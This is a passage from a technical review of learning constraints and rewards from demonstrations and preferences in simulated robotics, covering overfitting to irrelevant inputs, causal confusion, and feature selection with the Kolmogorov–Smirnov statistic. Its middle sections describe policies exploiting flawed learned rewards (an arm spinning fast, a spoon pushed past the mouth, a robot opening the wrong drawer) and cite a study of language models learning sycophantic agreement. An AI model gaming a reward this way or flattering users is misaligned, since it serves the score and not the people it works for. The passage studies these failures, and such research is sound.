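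The meaning of the NAD scores also depends on which variables NAD covers. Gaurav and colleagues say they compute it over a space that depends on the constraint function's inputs. Taken literally, this would put the all-inputs policy and the z-only policy on different grids, and their scores would not be comparable. But the appendix to Gaurav's thesis lists a single grid along z for both robots, so the comparison is probably fair. Because that grid ignores the robot's gait, the scores could understate the harm done by the extra inputs.

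The units of the scores are also unclear. Two distributions on a grid 10 units wide cannot be more than 10 units apart, yet one of the averages above is 10.16. If the scores count bins of 0.1, the gap of 1.77 on HalfCheetah corresponds to an average shift of less than 0.2 units along the track.

Finally, if overfitting were the main cause, Ant's NAD should rise more than HalfCheetah's, since Ant has five times as many inputs and the same number of demonstrations. But Ant's NAD rose by 18% and HalfCheetah's by 52%, though scores for different robots are not strictly comparable.

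Some overfitting is still likely, particularly on Ant, where the irrelevant inputs alone could separate the recordings. Gaurav's experiment does not distinguish it from a dependence on forward speed. Three further measurements would help:

- **The learned cost of new expert runs.** An overfitted constraint keeps the original 50 trajectories within the budget but charges new ones more. The expert here is itself a trained policy, so new runs cost only computing time.
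- **The NAD of a policy trained under the true rule.** Imperfect training would keep this score above zero too. If it came out near 5 on HalfCheetah, the all-inputs result would be compatible with an alternative constraint.
- **The same comparison with several hundred demonstrations.** Chance differences would shrink, while a dependence on speed would stay.

### Inputs chosen by hand

Gaurav and colleagues had earlier written that their method did not seem to overfit, but the constraint functions in those experiments had at most two inputs, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

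| Task | Numbers in state and action | Inputs to the constraint function |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with forbidden cells | 3 | the two position coordinates |
| Cart balancing a pole | 5 | cart position, direction of push |
| HalfCheetah | 24 | z |
| Ant | 121 | z |
| Highway driving, following a car | 15 | speed, gap to the car in front |
| Highway driving, changing lanes | 2 | distance to the target lane, sideways speed |

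For the two robots, this choice assumes most of the answer. If we already know that only z matters, we just need to find where along the track the cost begins, and 50 trajectories are plenty for that.

The car-following task is different because nobody knows the true rule. The data consist of about 100 recordings of real drivers on a German highway. The 13 unused numbers include the car's acceleration, its steering angle and whether it has hit another vehicle. The learned constraint requires a gap of roughly 60 to 80 metres at 20 metres per second and 125 to 150 metres at 40, or about three to four seconds of driving. This rule is plausible, but the constraint used only speed and gap, so it could not have expressed a rule about steering or braking. The experiment assumes that these two inputs are the right ones and estimates how the gap depends on speed. When Gaurav later listed the relevant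 inputs for the same task, again from his own knowledge of driving, he added two acceleration values and a processed version of the gap. The right inputs are therefore not obvious even for a familiar task, which is one reason to select them automatically.

Anwar and colleagues restricted the inputs for a different reason. They wanted to learn a constraint from one robot and apply it to another, just as a speed limit learned from one car should apply to every car. They used Ant to learn the rule against positions below −3, then transferred it to an Ant with two disabled legs and to Point, a simple robot that earns reward by circling the origin anticlockwise at a distance of 10 units.

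Point has no legs, so a constraint function that takes Ant's joint angles as inputs cannot run on it. For this transfer, Anwar and colleagues repeated the learning with only Ant's x and y coordinates as inputs. (Gaurav calls this x coordinate z.) The y coordinate was still irrelevant to the rule. Policies trained under the transferred constraint performed at expert level on both new agents.

The same test shows that using few inputs is not enough. Anwar and colleagues also transferred constraints from two simpler methods, a plain classifier and a version of imitation learning. Agents trained with these constraints never broke the rule, but they earned less reward than an agent trained without knowledge of the rule. Anwar and colleagues infer that the simpler methods' constraints forbade too much. The imitation-based method had done as well as theirs on the original Ant task, and the difference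 appeared only after transfer.

Their results on the original tasks are also evidence against the view that many inputs need many demonstrations. They reached expert-level performance on HalfCheetah from 10 expert trajectories and on Ant from 45, apparently with every input, since they describe the restriction to x and y as a change made for Point. With 10 trajectories per side and 23 irrelevant inputs, the expected largest chance difference could be as high as 1.24 standard deviations. The penalty they added against overfitting may partly explain these results. Another reason is that they measured reward and the number of violations on the task the constraint came from, a test that a function penalising backward speed would have passed.

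A constraint learned from a single input can still be inaccurate. Gaurav and colleagues ran Anwar and colleagues' method on Ant with z as the only input and the limit moved to −1. Its constraint error was 0.41, no better than that of a function that forbids nothing.

### Eighteen inputs and thirty demonstrations

The clearest reported success with many inputs comes from Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*. They start from the observation that an agent that breaks a rule also spends time in permitted places. Their method therefore treats the expert's states as allowed and the agent's states as unlabelled, and each round works out which of the unlabelled ones are probably forbidden:

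1. Train a policy under the current constraint and record trajectories from the same starting points as the demonstrations. Keep those that earn at least as much as the matching demonstration, with an allowance for an imperfect expert.
2. Compute how far each recorded state lies from its nearest neighbours among the expert's states, and mark it as forbidden if the distance exceeds a threshold.
3. From each trajectory, add the state closest to the marked ones, in case the true boundary runs nearer to the expert than the threshold allows.
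4. Train a classifier to separate the expert's states from the states marked in this round and all earlier ones.

On HalfCheetah, with the limit at −3, Peng and Billard gave the constraint function all 18 state numbers and 30 demonstrations. They compared four methods, including Anwar and colleagues' method, over ten runs each. Peng and Billard's method had the second-lowest rate of violations and the highest overlap between the learned and the true forbidden region. The overlap score is the number of sampled points in both regions divided by the number in at least one.

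This measure is better suited to detecting spurious dependence than NAD. Peng and Billard describe sampling the points uniformly from the state space, so a sampled state may combine a forbidden position with a forward speed. A function that relied on speed would misclassify many such states, even if the policy trained under it behaved like the expert.

Several differences from Gaurav's experiment could explain the better result, and the most important is probably the labelling. Labelling every state of a backward run as forbidden encourages the classifier to rely on speed over position. Peng and Billard's method leaves most of the permitted states in such a run unlabelled because they lie close to states the expert visited. It also keeps the states it marked in earlier rounds, which prevents the classifier from forgetting the backward runs once the policy stops making them.

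Peng and Billard rescale all 18 inputs to the same variance and count them equally when calculating distance, so the calculation does not single out the relevant input. With their threshold of 2.6, a state counts as forbidden if it differs from the nearest expert state by 2.6 standard deviations in position alone, or by just over 0.6 standard deviations in each of the 18 inputs. A state in a permitted position could therefore be labelled forbidden because of an unusual gait.

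Setting the threshold also relies on outside knowledge. Peng and Billard chose 2.6 by assuming that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were forbidden. That is reasonable for a robot that runs backwards most of the time, but someone would have to guess the figure for an unknown rule. They acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the threshold. Their task may also have been easier, because they left out the six motor commands and a limit at −3 leaves more room than one at −1 between the starting area and the forbidden region.

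The HalfCheetah results are reported only as training curves and a ranking, so the best of the four methods may still be inaccurate. In another task, a robot arm had to avoid cylinders in three-dimensional space, and the constraint function took only the three position coordinates as input. The learned constraint covered 94% of the forbidden region, but only 48% of what it forbade was truly forbidden, for an overlap score of 0.46. The policy trained under it broke the rule in fewer than 0.5% of steps, so a low violation rate does not rule out a constraint that is far too broad.

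Peng and Billard also chose the inputs by hand in their other tasks. To learn a limit on the arm's speed, they supplied only the three velocity commands and assumed the obstacles were already known. One of these inputs was effectively irrelevant, because its limit equalled the robot's own maximum. From 30 demonstrations, their method reached an average overlap of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for the method of Anwar and colleagues.

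On HalfCheetah, they did not run their method with the position alone. Their result therefore shows that a constraint learner can work with 18 inputs and 30 demonstrations, but it does not measure how much the other 17 inputs reduced accuracy.

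## What happens when a policy optimises the learned reward

A learned reward function can score unfamiliar states wrongly and still predict held-out comparisons well, because those comparisons come from the same kind of recordings as the training data. The errors matter once an agent trains to maximise the learned reward, because training moves the agent towards the states that score highest, and some of those states score highly only by mistake.

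Take a robot arm that should hold its fingertip at a target. Suppose the true reward at each step is minus the distance to the target, while the learned function is

r̂ = −distance + 0.01 × joint speed.

In the recordings, distances range from 0 to 0.3 and speeds from 0 to 2. The speed term adds at most 0.02, so the learned function ranks almost every pair of recordings correctly. But the arm can move much faster than that. At a speed of 50, it scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 even if the fingertip stays 0.3 away from the target, whereas holding still at the target scores 0. The best policy under r̂ therefore spins the arm, which raises the learned reward but lowers the true reward because the fingertip has left the target.

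Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general account of this drift. Their subject is language models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs, but the mathematics applies to any policy. They assume that training maximises the learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀. The best policy then multiplies the probability of each trajectory by exp(η r̂), up to a common factor, where η measures how hard training pushes. For any quantity g, the new average is E₀[g exp(η r̂)] / E₀[exp(η r̂)], and subtracting the old average gives

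change in the average of g = Cov₀(g, exp(η r̂)) / E₀[exp(η r̂)].

The subscript 0 marks averages and covariances under the initial policy. When η is small, the right-hand side is close to η · Cov₀(g, r̂). If g is an irrelevant input that has weight w in a linear reward function and varies independently of the other inputs, this becomes η · w · Var₀(g). An input with a small weight can therefore still change a lot if it varies widely under the initial policy. For example, an input with a tenth of another's weight but ten times its standard deviation moves by the same number of standard deviations.

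The formula only reweights behaviour that the initial policy already shows. Real training also produces new behaviour, such as speeds above any in the recordings, so the drift can go further than the formula predicts.

### Accurate rewards, failing robots

*A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this failure in rewards learned from preferences. Earlier evidence was mostly anecdotal. The paper's final version appeared in 2023 as *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

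The study used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target on a plane. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a particular spot on a person's arm. Each simulator comes with a hand-written reward, which Tien and colleagues treated as the true reward. They used it to label the comparisons and judge the final policies, but did not give it to the learner.

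Trajectories of varying quality came from a policy trained on the true reward, with between 0% and 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. The largest data set contained 324 trajectories and a comparison for every possible pair, or 52,326 comparisons. This number overstates the amount of evidence because each trajectory appears in 323 comparisons. A neural network with two hidden layers learned the reward function, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trained a policy on it for a million steps. The table gives averages over three training runs. "Preference policy" means the policy trained on the learned reward, and "reference policy" means the one trained on the true reward.

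| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test comparisons | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Success, preference policy | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success, reference policy | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| True reward, preference policy | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True reward, reference policy | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Learned reward, preference policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
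| Learned reward, reference policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the fault was in the learned reward rather than the policy training. If the learned reward had been sound and the training had failed, the reference policy would have scored higher under both rewards. Instead, the failing policy scored higher under the learned reward in all three tasks.

The high accuracies leave little room for error, but optimisation can amplify the error that remains. If the reward differences between paired trajectories follow a normal distribution, accuracy equals 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the learned and the true differences. Reacher's accuracy of 0.966 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.994, so in the recordings only about 1% of the variance in the learned differences is unrelated to the true reward.

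Adding comparisons had mixed effects. Feeding's success rate rose from 0.057 with the smallest data set (780 comparisons) to 0.603 with the largest, so a shortage of data probably explains part of that failure. Itch Scratching barely improved. In Reacher, test accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.966 while the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

HalfCheetah, the running robot from the constraint experiments, followed the same pattern as the other tasks with 780 comparisons, but not with 52,326. With the larger set, the learned reward gave the reference policy 816 and the preference policy only 191, correctly scoring the better runner higher. The preference policy still ran badly, which Tien and colleagues attribute to the policy training. They suggest that the learned reward ranked the two policies correctly because HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed,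 which the learned function received directly as an input.

### The spinning arm

Reacher's true reward is the negative sum of the fingertip's distance to the target and the squared size of the motor commands. The learned function received 13 inputs. The five relevant ones were the three components of the vector from the target to the fingertip and the two motor commands. The other eight were the sines and cosines of the two joint angles, the target's coordinates and the speeds of the two joints.

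In the recordings, joint speed happened to correlate slightly with reward, and the learned function rose slightly with the speed of each joint. The trained policy spun the arm very fast, which gave it far more learned reward than reaching for the target could have. Its true reward was lower than that of the policies trained on the smaller data sets.

Tien and colleagues traced the fault with saliency maps. They recorded a run of the trained policy, passed it through the reward network and calculated the gradient ∂r̂/∂xᵢ for every input at every time step. The gradient is the change in learned reward per unit of change in the input. The gradients for the joint speeds were small, so the fault would have been easy to miss from the gradients alone. They therefore also plotted how widely each input ranged over the run. The joint speeds had very large ranges, and a small gradient over a large range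 produces a large change in reward. The drift in Shapira and colleagues' formula depends on the same combination of weight and spread.

As a second diagnostic, Tien and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from the reward-learning recordings. They trained a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in the recordings from those in the policy's own runs. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between a state-action pair's probabilities in the two sources, and averaging it estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They added the divergences in both directions because the measure is not symmetric. In Reacher, the result confirmed that optimisation had taken the policy outside the recorded states, to ones in which the arm spun very fast.

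Neither diagnostic needs the true reward, so both can be used outside simulations, but both require a trained policy. The divergence shows only that behaviour has moved away from the recordings, which would also happen if the policy had found a better way to do the task. To interpret a saliency map, someone has to know that joint speed should not matter.

### Removing the irrelevant inputs

In the first version of the study, Tien and colleagues designed a few features that corresponded directly to the true reward and used only these to fit a linear reward function to 2,000 comparisons. The resulting policies succeeded in 99.7% of Feeding runs and 90.7% of Itch Scratching runs. Policies for Reacher did less well, earning a true reward of −18.5 when a good score was −3.75, probably because the features for that task left out the size of the motor commands.

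Adding the raw observations to these features made the policies worse, even though it gave the learned reward function strictly more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* had reported the same effect with the braking light. When a person steered the robot through ten demonstrations of Feeding, in place of the artificial recordings, the true reward again rose as the researchers removed raw observations and added the designed features.

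In the final version, which used neural networks, removing the irrelevant inputs generally improved the policies. The feeding task did not benefit. It had 21 irrelevant inputs, including the robot's joint angles and the person's head orientation, but its main error involved a relevant input.

In the feeding task, the true reward includes a penalty equal to the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The learned function received this distance only as a vector with three signed components. One component, d, is negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. Along this axis, the distance term in the true reward is −|d|. While the spoon stays in front of the face, −|d| equals d, so recordings made there don't reveal which of the two the reward depends on. The learned function rose almost steadily with d. Past the mouth, the true reward falls but the learned reward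 keeps rising, which encourages the robot to push the spoon into the head and beyond.

Feature selection does not correct this error. Dropping d would remove information the task needs, and dropping the 21 irrelevant inputs leaves d unchanged. After those inputs were removed, the divergence between the recordings and the policy's behaviour rose from 4.7 to 7.0. A designer could supply the absolute distance instead of its signed components, or record some runs with the spoon behind the head, but only after someone has noticed the error.

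In Itch Scratching, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the arm near the target, has moved since the last contact and does not press too hard. The inputs contained enough information to identify a scratch, but the learned reward did not combine them correctly, even with more comparisons, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. Adding one yes-or-no input that recorded a completed scratch greatly improved performance. Without it, the gradients in the saliency map stayed nearly constant throughout the run, as if each input were always good or always bad. This may explain the failure, because in the true reward the value of a movement depends on where the tool is.

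Hiding relevant inputs also produced spurious dependences, so removal helps only when the designer removes the right ones.

### Noisy labels and misleading accuracy

People's comparisons are not always consistent. Tien and colleagues imitated this by drawing each label at random with the probability the Bradley–Terry model assigns, so close pairs sometimes received the wrong label. The policies got worse, although under 3% of the labels were wrong.

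Noisy labels did more harm when the irrelevant inputs were present. In Feeding, they raised the divergence between the recordings and the policy's behaviour from 4.7 to 13.2 with the irrelevant inputs, and from 7.0 to 8.0 without them. The network may use the irrelevant inputs to fit the wrong labels, which would explain the difference.

Increasing the number of noisy comparisons led to worse policies. Reward functions trained on more comparisons had a validation accuracy of 0.995, compared with 0.985 for those trained on fewer, but their policies earned less reward and succeeded less often. Tien and colleagues suggest that the larger data sets contained a higher proportion of wrong labels, but the proportions they list, 2.7% and 2.9%, are nearly the same, so the result still lacks a good explanation. Someone choosing between these reward functions by validation accuracy would have chosen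 the worse one.

To see where accuracy goes wrong, Tien and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the true one directly. They used EPIC, a distance between reward functions introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC ignores differences in scale and shaping, and it depends on a chosen set of states and actions. The choice reversed the ranking in two comparisons:

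| Learned reward | Distance on the recordings | Distance on the policy's own states |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Feeding, correct labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |

The noisy reward and the larger network each looked slightly better on the recordings but were worse in the states the policy visited.

The same thing can happen when a reward comes from demonstrations. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* tested two versions of an inverse reinforcement learning method in a simple maze. Policies trained alongside the reward performed reasonably well in the training maze, but policies trained from scratch on the finished reward performed poorly. The paper suggests that the reward was adequate for the original policy's movements but wrong for the different movements a new policy tries while learning.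 A reward function can therefore look sound when it is tested only with the policy trained alongside it.

For language models too, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward only to the current policy's outputs, while benchmarks usually contain outputs from other sources. This difference may partly explain the weak correlation.

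Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for departing from the recordings, since those departures could be causing the failure. They subtracted the estimated divergence from the learned reward, but none of the four penalty strengths they tried helped. They had trained the classifier behind the estimate in advance and kept it fixed, so the policy could exploit the classifier's errors as well as the reward's. Adding new comparisons that included the policy's own runs did not fix the failure either.

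### Later experiments

Tien and colleagues' experiments combine several possible causes: irrelevant inputs, relevant inputs that are misused, and rewards that are hard to represent. Later studies better isolated the effect of irrelevant inputs.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stays there, still water predicts success. But an agent trained on a reward for still water can earn it by stopping anywhere. In three of the six tasks, the training and test environments are identical, so any shift in the data comes from the policy.

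In one of these tasks, which adds a row of lava to cross, the average return with ordinary preference learning was 8.7 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The spread is large because the learned function rewarded the goal in some runs and the irrelevant input in others. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a method avoids spurious dependence.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) studied Tien and colleagues' question in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using a simulated robot arm and two cubes. The arm had to handle the larger cube, which always had the same colour within each training task. At test time the colours were swapped. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary preference learning, trained on each task separately, before and after the swap. The reward function received either numerical descriptions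 of the scene or camera images.

| Task | Numbers, same colours | Numbers, swapped | Images, same colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 0.980 | 0.540 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Push | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.610 |
| Place | 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.460 |
| Pull | 1.000 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.053 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. With images, the Pull function preferred the wrong cube in about 95% of comparisons, so it had learned to follow colour. Accuracy was much higher with numerical inputs, and Push was almost unaffected, so a perfect correlation in the data does not always produce a strong dependence. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task improved ordinary preference learning only marginally.

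Here the experimenters caused the shift by swapping the colours. This makes the dependence easy to measure but gives little evidence of how far optimisation alone would amplify the dependence. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, described ways of measuring this amplification in robotics as largely undeveloped.

A month later, *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported such a measurement for large reward models that score videos of robots. The robot had to open the middle drawer. Before fine-tuning, it succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Fine-tuning its policy on the score from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model, raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the true reward raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within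 the margin of error.

In Tien and colleagues' tasks, poor true performance revealed the fault, but here true success rose along with the failure, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have seen no problem. The learned reward also did well on the usual accuracy check, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. This weakness barely showed in the average because most failures were runs in which the robot made little progress, and these were easy to recognise.

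Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that, under weak optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more frequent if its average learned reward exceeds the average over all runs. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, against 0.32 overall, so training made both more frequent, in place of low-scoring failures.

This condition depends only on the initial policy, so a developer can check it before training. Luo and colleagues ran the initial policy, labelled its outcomes, and compared the average score of the wrong-object runs with that of the runs these could replace. The check predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In one arrangement of a cube-stacking task, the check indicated a risk, and the share of runs that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. The check requires someone to name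 the failure in advance, so counting wrong targets would not have revealed the spinning arm.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Policies trained on Robometer's score opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% for the initial policy and 10.0% for policies trained on the true reward. *Robometer* (2026) had reported an online learning experiment on real hardware in which the success detector recorded 18 true successes and no false ones, but in Luo and colleagues' drawer task the same detector accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 73% of real successes.

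Luo and colleagues also removed the irrelevant information by putting every object the instruction did not name back in its starting position after each simulated run, rendering the images again and scoring them with Robometer. The position of the wrong drawer could then no longer raise the reward. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the robot no longer stacked the wrong cube at all. Rendering the images again without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from removing the irrelevant input. The method needs a simulator that can reset objects and an instruction that names everything relevant.

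Some reward errors do little damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, an error in an output's reward has a negligible effect if the initial policy is sufficiently unlikely to produce that output. Other errors speed up learning. If the reward function gives too little reward to a mediocre output that the policy already favours, training is less likely to get stuck on that output.

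The spinning arm can still be a problem, even though the initial policy would almost never spin that fast. This guarantee holds only for a limited training time, and the initial probability it allows for such speeds shrinks exponentially as that time grows. The policy can also reach high speeds gradually, without first finding them by chance, because each slightly faster run earns slightly more learned reward.

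## Selecting a constraint's inputs by comparing expert and nominal data

Tien and colleagues usually got better policies when they removed irrelevant inputs, but they could tell which inputs to remove because they knew the true reward. Constraint learning has mostly relied on the same kind of knowledge. In the experiments for *ILCL* (2025), a method for learning constraints that involve time, every constraint learner in the comparison received features related to the true constraint.

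Gaurav's thesis proposes choosing a constraint's inputs by comparing expert and nominal behaviour one input at a time and selecting those whose values differ most. He calls it the first method for feature selection in inverse constraint learning. He presented the work in a Waterloo seminar in March 2025, *Feature Selection for Inverse Constraint Learning in Reinforcement Learning*. The thesis followed in May, when the chapter was still to be submitted to a conference. No paper version seems to have appeared, and the csauthors.net bibliography *Ashish Gaurav*, which runs to 2025, lists nothing on feature selection.

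### Selecting inputs instead of compressing them

A designer could instead train a neural network to compress the inputs into a few numbers, called an embedding, and give the constraint function only those. Gaurav objects that people cannot necessarily interpret an embedding, whereas they can plot a constraint on one or two known quantities. He also argues that models trained on embeddings generalise poorly to unseen data, but he cites earlier research on reward learning for this and does not test embeddings himself.

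The running robot shows how the second problem could arise. Suppose a network compresses the position z and the forward speed v into the single number e = 0.6z + 0.8v. Since z and v are both high in the expert data and both low in the nominal data, e separates the two sets well. A constraint that requires e ≥ −0.6 matches the true rule, z ≥ −1, when the robot stands still. But at a forward speed of 2 it permits positions down to about −3.7, and at a backward speed of 1 it forbids positions below 0.33. The constraint function cannot correct this because it never receives z on its own. Dropping v from the inputs would have prevented any direct dependence on speed.

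### Labels for an unknown constraint

Feature selection is a standard problem in classification, where each example has a label and the algorithm selects the inputs that help predict it. In constraint learning, the label would be the cost of each state and action. But these costs are unknown when the inputs are selected, because the constraint learner uses those inputs to estimate them.

Gaurav uses the data set that each example came from as a substitute label. Expert examples get 0 and nominal examples get 1, because a learned constraint function should permit expert behaviour and forbid nominal behaviour. He considers three sizes of example. The counts below assume that each data set contains 50 trajectories of 1,000 steps.

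| What receives a label | Number of examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A whole data set | 2 | Far too few examples |
| A trajectory | 100 | Still few, and trajectories can differ in length |
| A state-action pair | 100,000 | Single steps may not deserve the label |

A soft constraint's budget applies to an average, so labelling whole data sets would fit it best. Labelling trajectories would fit a hard constraint. Gaurav labels state-action pairs instead, because they supply enough examples and all have the same number of inputs.

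This choice depends on two simplifying assumptions. One is that every label is exactly 0 or 1, although a learned cost can lie anywhere in between. The other is that each state-action pair is allowed or forbidden regardless of the rest of the run.

Both assumptions can fail on the running robot, whose backward runs start in permitted territory but receive the label 1 throughout. Under a soft constraint, the opposite error also occurs. With a budget of 15, the expert may take some steps beyond the limit, and those pairs receive the label 0 although their true cost is 1. A budget also can't be translated exactly into labels for single steps, because a run may still be within budget on its first visit to a forbidden position but over budget by its thirtieth.

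More importantly, forward speed also predicts these labels, so a selection method that works perfectly on them can still choose an irrelevant input.

### Four baselines from classification

Once every example has a label, any feature selection method for classification can run on the data. Gaurav uses four filter methods as baselines, which are fast because they score the inputs from the data without training a model. He prefers them to evolutionary searches, which scale badly to large input spaces, and to methods that learn an embedding, which need a lot of training data.

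The baselines measure how much an input X reveals about the label Y by their mutual information,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once we know X. If expert and nominal examples are equally common, H(Y) is 1 bit, so an input that determines the label shares 1 bit of mutual information with it, and an unrelated input shares 0.

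Taking the inputs with the highest scores would often select several versions of the same information. The baselines therefore choose one input at a time and take account of the set S already selected. Conditional infomax feature extraction (CIFE) picks the X that maximises

I(X; Y) − sum over U in S of [I(U; X) − I(U; X | Y)].

The first term measures how much information X gives about the label. The bracket takes the information X shares with a selected input U and subtracts what they would still share if we knew the label. The difference is the part of their overlap that concerns the label, and CIFE subtracts it from X's score.

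The other three handle overlap differently:

- **Maximum relevance minimum redundancy (MRMR)** subtracts the average of I(U; X) over the selected inputs, whether or not the overlap concerns the label.
- **Conditional mutual information maximisation (CMIM)** calculates how much X adds about the label when we already know U. It takes the lowest such value over all selected inputs and picks the X for which this value is highest.
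- **Double input symmetrical relevance (DISR)** pairs X with each selected input in turn. It divides the information the pair gives about the label by the joint entropy of the pair and the label, and adds up the results.

Two small cases with yes-or-no inputs show how much these details matter. In the first, the selected input U is identical to the label, so no other input can add information about the label. The candidates for the next selection are an exact copy of U and a coin flip. In the second, the label is 1 exactly when U differs from another input, its partner. Neither input alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it.

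| Case | Candidate | CIFE | MRMR | CMIM | DISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U equals the label | Copy of U | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U equals the label | Coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| U and partner determine the label | Partner | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| U and partner determine the label | Coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DISR gives its highest score to the useless copy, because the pair's score includes information that U already provided. MRMR gives the partner the same score as a coin flip. CIFE and CMIM score both cases correctly, but on real data they also require estimating the information from samples. For continuous inputs such as positions and speeds, this usually means sorting the values into bins or fitting a density, and the result can depend on how the bins or density are chosen. In Gaurav's experiments, all four baselines ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one on a driving task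 with only five inputs.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

*Consistent Nonparametric Different-Feature Selection via the Sparsest k-Subgraph Problem* (2017) states the general problem of finding the inputs that differ between two samples. The solution is a set of inputs such that the remaining inputs have the same joint distribution in both samples, but no longer do if any member of the set is added to them. The paper has to assume that only one such set exists. U and its partner violate this assumption because each has the same distribution in both samples and only their joint distribution differs, so removing either one makes the samples match.

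Gaurav uses a simpler comparison that treats every input separately. For one input, let F_E(x) be the share of expert values that are at most x, and F_N(x) the same share for the nominal values. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = maximum over x of |F_E(x) − F_N(x)|.

It is 0 if the two shares agree everywhere and 1 if a single cut separates all the expert values from all the nominal ones. The calculation needs no bins, only two sorted lists. Take the expert values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and the nominal values −3, −2, −1, 0.5, 1.5:

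| x | F_E(x) | F_N(x) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The statistic is 0.6. To decide whether such a gap could be chance, the KS test starts from the hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution. With n values in one sample and m in the other, it rejects this hypothesis if

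D > √(−½ ln(α/2)) · √((n + m)/(nm)),

where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. Gaurav uses the common value 0.01, which makes the first factor 1.63. With five values on each side, the second factor is 0.63 and the threshold is 1.03. Since D cannot exceed 1, the formula can never reject with samples this small, even if every expert value lies above every nominal one.

The formula is an approximation for large samples, and an exact calculation is slightly less strict. If both samples come from the same distribution, all 252 ways of splitting ten different values into two groups of five are equally likely. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one arising by chance. Only two splits separate the groups completely, so complete separation has a p-value of 2/252, or 0.008, just low enough to reject the hypothesis that the distributions are the same.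 The gap of 0.6 in the example is still unremarkable, because 90 of the 252 splits produce one at least as large.

Large samples create the opposite problem. With 50 values on each side the threshold is 0.33, but with 50,000 it is only 0.010. If every step of 50 long trajectories counts as a separate value, a difference of little more than one percentage point is enough to reject the null hypothesis. But consecutive steps of a trajectory are not independent, so this threshold is too low. Shuffling whole trajectories between the two groups many times and comparing the observed gap with the shuffled ones would give a more accurate p-value.

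Under the formula, ranking the inputs by statistic or by p-value gives the same order, because every input has the same number of values. With the shuffling test, the input with the largest statistic may not have the lowest p-value, because chance alone produces larger gaps in inputs that change slowly during a run than in ones that change quickly.

### Why a difference might indicate relevance

Gaurav justifies the statistic by noting that constraint learning succeeds when the agent's visits match the expert's. He assumes that the overall mismatch correlates with the mismatch in each input, and more strongly for the inputs that differ most. He argues that an input probably has little effect on the constraint if its distribution is nearly the same in both data sets while the constraint values differ.

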